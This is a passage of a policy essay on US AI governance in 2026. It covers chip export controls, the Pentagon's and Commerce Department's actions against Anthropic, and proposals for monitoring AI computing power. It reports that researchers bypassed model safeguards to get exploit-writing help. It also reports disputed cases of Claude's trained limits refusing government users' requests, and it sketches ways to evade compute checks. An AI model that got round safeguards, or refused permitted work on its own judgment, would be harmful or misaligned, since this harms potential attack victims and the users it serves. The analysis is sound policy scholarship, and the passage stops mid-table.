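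The companies that pay the charge are best placed to challenge it in court, but they have a reason to keep quiet because they will need more licences. Firms seeking encryption licences in the 1990s had the same reason. Huang told Congress that Nvidia would comply if the government adopted the charge through proper procedures and applied it to the whole industry.

The arrangement has brought in little money so far. The Commerce Department licensed nearly 580,000 H200s for Chinese buyers, but in July 2026 one of its officials told Congress that "very few" had arrived. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, citing three unnamed people, reports that the head of export controls, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz 2026) reports that Nvidia then sold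 $2.4 billion worth of the chips to China in a single quarter and stopped shipping them in November. A 25 per cent share of that quarter's sales would have been $600 million. The halt came a day after Washington issued tighter export rules, and it left the future of the arrangement in doubt.

### Whether the chip controls slowed China

The best evidence that the controls worked is the shortage of chips in China. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. His bureau later licensed almost three times as many H200s. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. John Moolenaar (2025), Republican chairman of the House committee on China, opposed the H200 sales because the chips were "generations beyond" what China could make itself.

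The controls also had gaps. DeepSeek trained the model that made it famous on about 2,000 Nvidia H800s, which had been legal to sell to China until October 2023. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, a range so wide that the scale of the smuggling remains largely unknown. Some members of Congress want chips to report their location for this reason. Chinese firms could also rent computing power in other countries, which the rules of November 2026 try to restrict. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China says in *Moolenaar* (2026) that Nvidia's engineers helped DeepSeek with a model that the Chinese military later used. If so, the military danger was real and the controls failed to contain it.

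Critics argue that the controls helped China to build its own industry. Jensen Huang made this case in May 2026 (Fox Business, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*), though he had an obvious interest in selling there. Cremean (2025), who had no such interest, concluded in *AI Export Controls* that controls on AI hardware bring limited benefits and could backfire. By August 2026 Chinese-made chips dominated the Chinese market, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, and Beijing was itself restricting imports of the H200. Its willingness to turn away the best chips on offer suggests that it was not desperate for computing power, although it may have accepted a shortage for a few years so that Chinese chipmakers would have customers. It had also been trying to replace American chips since well before the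 2022 controls.

The controls probably reduced the computing power available to Chinese developers, at least until 2025, but did not stop them from building strong models. Nobody can say how much stronger the models would have been with unlimited chips. The effect on the Chinese military is even harder to judge, because an army needs far fewer chips to run a model than a company needs to train one.

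## The US government's 2026 actions against Anthropic

The chip controls target a foreign rival, although American companies bear part of the cost. In 2026 the US government used two security powers against an American AI developer, Anthropic. In February and March the Pentagon excluded the company from its supply chain after a public quarrel over how the armed forces could use its models. In June the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two new models because they could help hackers. Different departments took these actions and gave different reasons, which is a reason not to treat them as a single campaign. The evidence about the Pentagon's motives is also much better than the evidence about the Commerce Department's, because two courts have examined the Pentagon's.

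### The quarrel over "all lawful uses"

The fullest account of the dispute is the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by Judge Rita Lin. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time, the terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks and attacks a target without a human decision.

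In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, in e-mails that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate what AI made possible in surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

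The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the law should determine what the armed forces do, and that suppliers should not add their own limits. An officer mid-operation cannot wait for a company to decide whether its terms allow the next step. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports the government's claim that Anthropic might cut off the military at any time because of its "ideological" views on safety.

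That is a good reason to buy from another company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that he had many other vendors. But he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop the Pentagon, its partners and all other agencies from working with it. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats contradict each other, because Claude cannot be both too risky for the government to use and so important that it must force Anthropic to supply it.

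Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic. The Treasury and the State Department cut ties within days. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude, and the agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons told its teams to pause work involving Claude.

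### Why the case went to two courts

Hegseth relied on two statutes. The first dates from 2010, when Congress worried that global supply chains exposed the Pentagon to attacks on its computer systems. It covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Anthropic challenged its designation under this statute before Lin in San Francisco.

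The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its definition is similar but refers to "any person" who may "otherwise manipulate" a product, instead of an adversary who may subvert a system. Congress required challenges under this Act to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue there as well.

### Judge Lin's rulings

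On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction against Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the designation under the 2010 law. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means. By then more than a hundred business customers had told Anthropic they were worried about dealing with it, and the company expected to lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 if the measures stood. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

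Lin's final ruling came on 27 August. The government's whole case for the designation under the 2010 law was a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after Hegseth had announced the decision. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations. But Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that once it hands over a finished model, it cannot change the model, switch it off or see how the Pentagon uses it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" future versions. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it, and that nobody had explained why those tests would not be enough.

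She also found faults in the procedure. Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it instead, while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Officials do not usually negotiate with a company they believe is planning sabotage, yet the government kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed it, Michael e-mailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." In April the government was discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model, to defend important software.

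Lin relied on what officials had written to decide the central question of motive. Michael's reasons for calling Anthropic a greater risk included its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth had accused it of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She rejected only the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and the claims against some of the agencies.

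The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract quietly. Lin thought this unproven, partly because she read a government filing as conceding that Anthropic could not have avoided the measures by accepting the terms. That reading is questionable, because Hegseth's ultimatum had offered the company that way out. The ultimatum suggests that officials wanted to force a contract term on Anthropic as well as to punish it for speaking. That would be using a power meant for saboteurs as leverage in a commercial negotiation, whether or not Anthropic had criticised anyone.

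### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces part of the court's 8 April order, which left the designation under the 2018 Act in force while the case continued. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the fact that the United States was then fighting a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

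On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, who had also written the opinion against Changji Esquel, wrote the majority opinion. Anthropic trains limits into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in a military operation abroad. The majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably doubt whether Claude would work when needed. On free speech, it found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

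Lin had considered the same incidents and given them less weight. In the best-documented refusals, a public health agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to resolve the problem. The dispute over the operation began when an unnamed Anthropic executive raised a question with a software contractor. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

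However, the majority's worry applies even without a remote off-switch. A model that nobody can alter may still refuse an order because of how its maker trained it, and tests cannot cover every order an officer might give. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of models that shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing. But other companies' models are black boxes too, and the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its rivals.

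The judges in Washington disagreed mainly over the word "manipulate". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, describes both readings. The majority took the word to mean arranging or controlling something skillfully, so it asked "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, in dissent, read it alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously" and concluded that Congress had meant hostile acts of deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a supply-chain risk if it is willing and able to enforce a contractual limit that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

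The phrase "any person" gives the majority some support, since it does not restrict the 2018 Act to foreign enemies. But Henderson's objection is serious, because software licences routinely limit what a buyer may do, and a supplier that openly states its limits during negotiations behaves very differently from one that hides a flaw in its product. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words describe the threats it had in mind.

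### Where the designation stands

Both rulings can take effect because they concern different orders. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own supply chain under the 2018 Act. Lin's ruling struck down the designation under the 2010 law and Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors, and blocked Trump's order to the rest of the government.

Hegseth's announcement prohibited contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, but the government later narrowed the ban. Its lawyers told the court that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

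On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November.

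The courts disagree about free speech, but the breadth of the February orders is the best evidence that officials wanted to punish Anthropic. The fear that Claude might refuse an instruction in battle is a reason to keep it out of weapons and command systems. It does not explain why the Treasury had to stop using it, or why a firm that sells boots to the army should not use it to write advertisements. The Pentagon could have met its stated need by quietly buying from a rival.

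### The export order of June

The Commerce Department's action began with a product launch. In April Anthropic had limited access to an earlier version of Mythos because of its skill at hacking. Epoch AI (June 2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, though the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Events then moved quickly:

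- On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It called for a voluntary framework under which AI companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement.
- On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.
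- On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an is-informed letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.
- On 26 June a second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain "trusted partners" for Mythos 5. The partners included American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed off.
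- On 30 June the department withdrew the remaining controls, 18 days after imposing them.

According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, an American company reportedly prompted the first letter by telling senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. A user could then have the models look for flaws unknown to software makers and write working code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them, as Egan noted at the time.

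### The two legal grounds

Lutnick's letter rested on two provisions. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. Interim controls suit a new danger well because the Commerce Department can impose them before it has written a detailed rule. However, the same section requires the government to identify such technologies through an interagency process with public comment, and the government had not publicly put Anthropic's models through that process.

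The other provision lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that this concern had some factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do. But the letter required a licence for every foreign person in every country, including Anthropic's own Canadian engineers. The department could have defended a worldwide rule by arguing that spies can pose as citizens of other countries, but the regulation refers to specific exports, and Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for applying it so widely.

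It was also unclear what Anthropic was supposed to be exporting. Export law controls commodities, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. The Biden administration's rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration never enforced, would have controlled a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run a copy of the model. The June letter controlled the model itself, and the department did not say which controlled item the model was needed to develop, produce or use.

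### Why remote access mattered

Most people who use Claude never receive a copy of it. The model runs in a data centre, which sends back only the answers. In advisory opinions on similar services in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department told companies that letting a foreign customer use software on a remote computer was not an export if the customer did not receive the technology or source code. Cloud companies relied for years on these opinions, which were still on the department's website when Lutnick signed his letter.

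In the letter, the department treated an answer sent over the internet as a release of the controlled model. By that reasoning, many routine cloud services would also count as exports. A foreign customer who uses a security program to check a website for flaws receives only a result, as does one who rents computing power to train a model.

The department had a practical reason for changing its view. A hacker who wants to break into a hospital needs working attack code, and the code is just as useful whether the model that wrote it runs in Virginia or on the hacker's own machine. The older opinions concerned programs that did much less for remote users. But that is an argument for changing the law, and Congress was already considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department regulate remote use of controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that Congress thought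 the department lacked this power. The bill is fairly weak evidence of that, since legislators sometimes propose a law only to remove doubt, but together with three official opinions it makes the department's position hard to defend.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, soon sued to have the order struck down, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its statutory authority. That argument probably had the best chance of succeeding, because export decisions are exempt from most other kinds of judicial review. But the order was withdrawn, so the government can argue that there is nothing left to decide. If a court agrees, the department could use the same legal theory for another order without any judge having examined it.

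### A review system without published rules

OpenAI received no such order but also limited its next release. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, it announced GPT-5.6. It said that, at the government's request, it would first offer its new models only to a small group of trusted partners, whose participation it had disclosed to officials. It called this a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later releases.

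Two weeks earlier, the government had shown that it could shut down a competitor's best models with a private letter. OpenAI may have agreed because it shared the government's concerns or wanted to avoid bad publicity. But a company in its position would have found it hard to refuse, even though the executive order described the system as voluntary.

The administration still has not published the framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system and points out that outsiders do not know which models it covers, who may see the framework, or whether participating companies may also share their models with foreign governments. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that officials were declining to disclose more. Some details of the tests should stay secret because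 a hostile government could use them to find weaknesses, but that reason does not apply to the list of models covered or to how companies can challenge decisions.

In October Emil Michael said that the government could use export controls on AI laboratories that did not cooperate. He may have meant only laboratories that refuse to fix a dangerous flaw, which would be an ordinary safety power. If he also meant laboratories that reject the Pentagon's contract terms, the government could use the controls as leverage in contract negotiations. Without published rules, a company has no written standard for telling which meaning an official intends.

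China reviews models too, and its rules are public. Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules also require the output to reflect "core socialist values", so the review serves censorship as well as safety. Publishing the rules makes a review system more predictable but does not limit it to legitimate purposes. China also restricts the export of algorithms. In August 2020, the month Trump ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell its American business, China added recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted exports, which gave it a say over the sale.

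### Danger, leverage or improvisation

The government's defenders can describe the June order as an urgent response to a real danger, lifted once the danger had passed. This fits the order's timing, three days after Fable 5's launch, and the department's decision to restore access first for organisations that protect critical infrastructure, which needed the models for defence. The treatment of OpenAI also suggests that officials were worried about powerful models in general. But there is no public account of what Anthropic fixed between 12 and 30 June. If the company was right that rival models had the same weakness, the department should have written to their makers as well.

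Others suspect that the government was putting pressure on a critic. Egan reported this speculation in June and linked it to the Pentagon's designation. Anthropic was suing the government in two courts at the time, and a senior official had publicly accused the company of recklessness. Michael's later remark makes the suspicion more plausible, but he works for the Pentagon and spoke four months after the Commerce Department acted. There is also no public sign that Anthropic gave anything up. It kept its two restrictions and was still filing briefs against the Pentagon in July and August. If officials wanted to end the lawsuits or change the contract, the order failed. They may have wanted something less visible, such as a promise to submit future models for review.

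The evidence that the government was improvising is stronger. Ten days before the letter, Trump had set up a voluntary system, which gave officials no way to act against a model already on sale. They turned to an export law, and because it relied on nationality, Anthropic cut off everyone, including American hospitals and banks. Two weeks later, officials had to exempt the company's own engineers. Egan thought that without broader AI safety rules, the department might have no option except private orders like this one. The episode therefore supports the view that officials gain arbitrary power when there are no clear rules.

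Improvisation explains the officials' choice of tool but not their motive. They could have been responding to a real emergency or trying to put pressure on Anthropic. The original report on the bypass would help distinguish these motives by showing how serious the bypass was, especially if officials or independent testers had tried the same method on other companies' models. Records of the talks between 12 and 30 June would show whether the department asked only for better safeguards or also raised the lawsuits, the Pentagon contract or Anthropic's public statements. The government's response to the next serious flaw would also help, particularly if the flaw were in a model from a company on good terms with the White House.

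## Proposals to monitor AI computing power

The June order against Anthropic came after the company had finished both models. Many researchers want governments to find out about dangerous models earlier, during training, by monitoring "compute", the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models.

### Why chips attract regulators

Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues made the standard case for monitoring computing power in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A company cannot easily hide a large training run, because it needs thousands of chips in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. A supplier can refuse to sell a chip, whereas anyone who has a dataset or an algorithm can copy it. The chip supply also depends on very few firms, including Nvidia, TSMC and the Dutch company ASML, which is the only maker of the machines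 that print the finest circuits.

Compute is also easy to count. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes how the European Union's AI Act uses this. If training a general-purpose model took more than 10^25 calculations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk" and gives its developer extra duties. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10^15 calculations a second. If a training run achieves 40 per cent of that speed, 10,000 chips do 4 × 10^18 calculations a second and reach the threshold in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. A regulator who knows how many chips a company has can therefore estimate what the company could train.

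### Chip registers and checks on cloud customers

The least intrusive proposal is a register of advanced AI chips by serial number. Makers would report each first sale, and owners would report when they resold or scrapped a chip. The government would learn how much compute each company, university and agency held, and it could notice when chips went missing. Few individuals would appear in the register, since one chip costs tens of thousands of dollars. But officials could use it to decide whose chips to requisition in an emergency or which firms to press for favours, and a foreign military would value it as a list of targets.

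Many AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies, so a register would show who owned the chips but not who used them. Identity checks would fill that gap by requiring cloud companies to find out who their large customers were, who owned them and what they wanted the compute for. In January 2021 President Trump ordered rules of this kind for foreign customers, to stop hackers from renting American servers. In October 2023, before any customers had been checked under the plan, President Biden's AI order widened its purpose to cover foreigners who trained large AI models. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in January 2024 but had not adopted them when Trump revoked Biden's order a year later.

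Janet Egan and Lennart Heim have suggested a narrower check. A cloud company would count the hours each customer used its chips and flag anyone who approached a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. This would keep the work private, but the government would still learn who was doing it. A customer could also stay under the threshold by dividing the work among several cloud companies. To prevent that, the government would have to combine the companies' records, which would let it see which firms were preparing new models, including firms that compete with its own contractors.

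### How bank reporting spread

Checks on cloud customers copy the "know your customer" rules for banks. The Bank Secrecy Act has required American banks to keep records and report large cash transactions since 1970. Congress passed it mainly to catch tax evaders and organised criminals who used secret foreign accounts. In 1976 the Supreme Court ruled that customers have no constitutional right to privacy in the records their bank holds. A court might rule the same way on a cloud company's customer files.

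In the 1990s, as governments fought drug money, banks also began sending the Treasury reports on customers whose behaviour seemed suspicious. Banks are not allowed to tell customers about these reports. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the Patriot Act added intelligence work against international terrorism to the law's purposes and made banks verify the identity of new customers. In March 2025 the Treasury used the system against drug cartels by temporarily requiring money-transfer and similar businesses in 30 ZIP codes near the Mexican border to file cash reports at a lower threshold of $200.

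Elsewhere, inflation extended the rules to sums of lower real value without any new decision. The Treasury set the cash reporting threshold at $10,000 in 1972, and it was still $10,000 in 2024. If it had risen with inflation, it would have been about $75,000.

In the year to September 2023, financial institutions filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity and 20.8 million of large cash transactions. The Government Accountability Office found in 2024 that law-enforcement agencies had looked at only about 5 per cent of the cash reports from the previous decade. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, surveyed its members in 2018 and found that police followed up about 4 per cent of their suspicious-activity reports. That figure may be too low, because banks want fewer duties and the police can use a report without contacting the bank that sent it. The tax agency's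 criminal investigators also say that most of the people they recommend for prosecution appear in such reports. Still, a bank risks a fine if it misses a criminal but no penalty if it reports an innocent customer, so it has an incentive to report too much. A cloud company under similar rules would have the same incentive.

Some governments have used rules against money laundering and terrorist financing to investigate their critics. Since October 2001 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets these rules, has told countries to stop terrorists from exploiting charities. In July 2020 Serbia's anti-money-laundering office told banks to hand over the transaction records of 37 organisations and 20 people, many of them human-rights groups and investigative journalists. That December Turkey passed a law whose title referred to the financing of weapons of mass destruction.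 It let the interior minister suspend association staff charged with terrorism, a charge Turkish prosecutors had often brought against critics. The task force acknowledged such misuse and in 2023 revised its standard to demand narrower, proportionate measures, but many countries had already written the broad version into law.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A location check goes further than a register because the government does not have to trust what the owner reports. The main American proposal is the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China. It was not yet law as of 9 December 2026, but negotiators had put it in the annual defence bill, whose text the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released on 8 December. Congress was on track to pass the bill within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after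 Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

In June, Michigan congressman Huizenga (2026) offered the House a detailed proposal, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which negotiators may since have changed. It gave the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for exported data-centre chips. The department could choose on-site audits, written assurances from a trusted company, electronic location checks or some other method. It could also keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip. The users on that record would be foreign companies, universities and governments, including those in allied countries.

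American firms would supply much of the information. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a cost estimate for an earlier version, notes that firms that make, sell or transfer the chips would have to answer the department's requests, even if they do not need an export licence. The office expected the work to need only ten extra staff, at a cost of $12 million through 2031.

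Huizenga's text did not direct the department to require a kill switch or to apply the rules to chips inside the United States, but it did not forbid either. It left intact the department's broad powers under the 2018 export law and carried over that law's exemption from ordinary judicial review. It also did not specify when the department must delete the location record or which purposes the record may serve. An official could consult it to find smuggled chips or, before a trade negotiation, to learn how dependent an ally was on American hardware.

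At least one supporter has already proposed a second use for the record. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, argues that Congress should make the record compulsory, partly because it could help verify a future AI treaty. That might be a very good use, but it differs from Congress's reason for collecting the data, which would be to catch smugglers.

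In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. In December 2025 it had already announced a tool that lets customers monitor their own chips across several data centres.

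### Proving a chip's rough location from signal delay

The electronic method in the bill can show that a chip is outside China without showing what the chip is doing. Engineers have demonstrated it on H100s, as Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, notes. It works as follows:

1. A computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer.
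2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back. It cannot prepare the answer in advance, because it does not know the number.
3. The server stops the timer and checks that the signature came from the right chip.
4. Since no signal travels faster than light, the server can calculate the greatest possible distance to the chip.

Suppose the server is in Singapore and the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so the signal covered at most 3,000 km there and back, and the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. It can't be on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, or on the Chinese mainland, which is further still.

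A smuggler can delay a chip's answer, which makes the chip seem further away, but cannot make the answer arrive sooner. Chips that haven't been smuggled can also answer slowly, because signals in glass fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and cables rarely run straight. If a chip in Jakarta took 20 milliseconds to answer, the delay would show only that it was within 3,000 km of the server, an area that includes southern China. A slow answer is therefore a reason to try again or use a nearer server, not evidence of smuggling.

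The check does not reveal the chip's calculations, its user's data, the building it is in or who is using it remotely. A Chinese company could therefore rent a chip in Malaysia without failing the check. A skilled thief might also extract the secret key and put it in a decoy computer in Singapore.

Whoever runs the servers can see which chip answered, from which network address and when, so the system's privacy depends on who that is. If the chip's maker ran them and told the government only about chips that repeatedly failed, officials would have no central file of every chip's movements, much as decentralised infection-tracing apps gave them no list of contacts. The record that Huizenga's text allows would remove much of that protection.

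### Training reports and devices on the chip

If companies had to report large training runs, the government would learn about models that nobody outside the company had seen. Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 calculations, along with their security measures and the results of their safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which Defense Secretary Hegseth later threatened to use against Anthropic. Officials could use such reports to prepare for a model that was good at hacking, or to press a company to change a product before the public knew it existed.

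A fixed threshold covers more developers every year, as the bank threshold did. Ansari reports that the compute used to train the leading models has doubled about every six months. If that continued for five years, the compute used in the largest runs would grow about 1,000-fold, and many smaller developers would have crossed a threshold set for the leaders. But better algorithms let developers do more with less compute, so a dangerous model might also fall below the threshold. Regulators would need to keep revising it in both directions.

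Governments also have no independent way to check what developers report. Software can use data on a customer's power and network use to predict whether the customer is training a model, and in one set of tests it was right 95 per cent of the time. If 100 of a cloud company's 10,000 jobs were training runs, and the software were 95 per cent accurate on both kinds of job, it would flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs. About 84 per cent of the flagged jobs would therefore not be training runs. To tell them apart, somebody would have to ask the customers or inspect their work. Nobody has systematically tested how well the software works when customers try to fool it.

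Devices on the chip could measure its use directly, and some could stop it. Ansari describes three designs:

- Thousands of tiny circuits each hold an allowance that runs down as the chip works, and the chip needs a new licence to continue. With 10,000 circuits of at most 40,000 transistors each, the device would take up 400 million of an H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5 per cent.
- A separate guard processor in a tamper-proof case monitors all the instructions and data that enter or leave the chip.
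- Regulators read the counters that Nvidia already builds into its chips to help engineers find faults. This is the cheapest design and the easiest to cheat.

No working prototype of a secure meter exists. Ansari cites an estimate that developing the meter would take 18 months to 4 years, and that it would take another 4 years for enough data centres to have the new chips.

A meter would show the state how much computing each data centre was doing. A chip licence that expires would also let the state stop that computing. In June 2026 the Commerce Department needed Anthropic to obey its letter. With licensed chips, officials could decline to renew the licence instead, and that possibility could put pressure on a company in a contract dispute with the government.

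*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) objects to chips that would inspect calculations for malicious use. Ball calls such a feature at least "a government-mandated security vulnerability" and at worst a backdoor through which the government could watch all AI work on those chips. He cites the Salt Typhoon intrusion into American phone networks, but the Vodafone Greece wiretaps support his point better.

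The objection applies most strongly to the guard processor, because it handles the customer's data. A hacker who took over a landmark server would learn roughly where chips were but could not read or stop their work. Ball himself later helped draft the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which recommended exploring location checks.

Foreign buyers may not trust that distinction. The same month, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained backdoors, pointing to American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that they did, said governments should not require kill switches, and cited the Clipper chip as a warning. Ball also argues that each new control on chips gives other countries another reason to make their own chips, and that once they do, the United States can no longer control AI through chips.

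### Extinction risk and concentrated power

Some researchers accept these dangers because they expect something worse. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that companies may soon build AI far more capable than people without knowing how to control it, and that human extinction would be the likely result. They want countries to build an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical systems needed to monitor advanced AI work everywhere and stop it on demand. Under their plan, countries would eventually halt this work worldwide, perhaps for decades.

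They also rate how likely each of four paths is to end in "bad lock-in", such as a lasting global dictatorship. The Off Switch gets a middling rating, the same as today's light regulation, while a race by the US government to control AI alone gets a high one. The ratings are judgements without probabilities, but they suggest that even strong supporters of monitoring should care a lot about who does it, and the Chip Security Act would leave the records with one government. The case for accepting a middling risk of dictatorship depends heavily on the forecast of extinction. Caplan made a similar concession about world government, but only if humanity was otherwise doomed.

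Sastry and colleagues were more cautious. They proposed several kinds of compute governance but warned that it could invade privacy and concentrate power in governments or a few companies. They wanted regulators to leave small-scale and non-AI computing alone. A laboratory with a few dozen chips would then not have to report anything unless someone later lowered the threshold.

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, rejected licensing and surveillance of AI development in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, has too many uses for its maker to rule out all the harmful ones, so the only sure way to prevent misuse is to keep people from having full access to the model. But the companies that build it and the governments that supervise them would keep that access. Howard warned that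 if AI becomes as powerful as the advocates of licensing expect, these companies and governments would gain enormous power over everyone else, and people who wanted that power would try to take them over.

Events in June 2026 gave his argument some support. For four days, the government decided which outside organisations could use Mythos 5, although some needed it to defend critical infrastructure.

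Howard proposes instead to keep development open and regulate harmful uses. That works for fraud, where the police can catch the offender and a court can order compensation for the victims. It works much less well if a single user could start an epidemic, because punishment would come too late and a developer could not recall a published model.

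## How control powers spread: what the cases share and where they differ

Here are the answers to the five questions for each regime that has been in force:

| Regime | Stated purpose | Later use | Who decided on it | What checked it | Effect on the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear secrecy | Protect bomb designs | Hiding fallout and accident studies | Atomic Energy Commission | Later disclosure | Uncertain |
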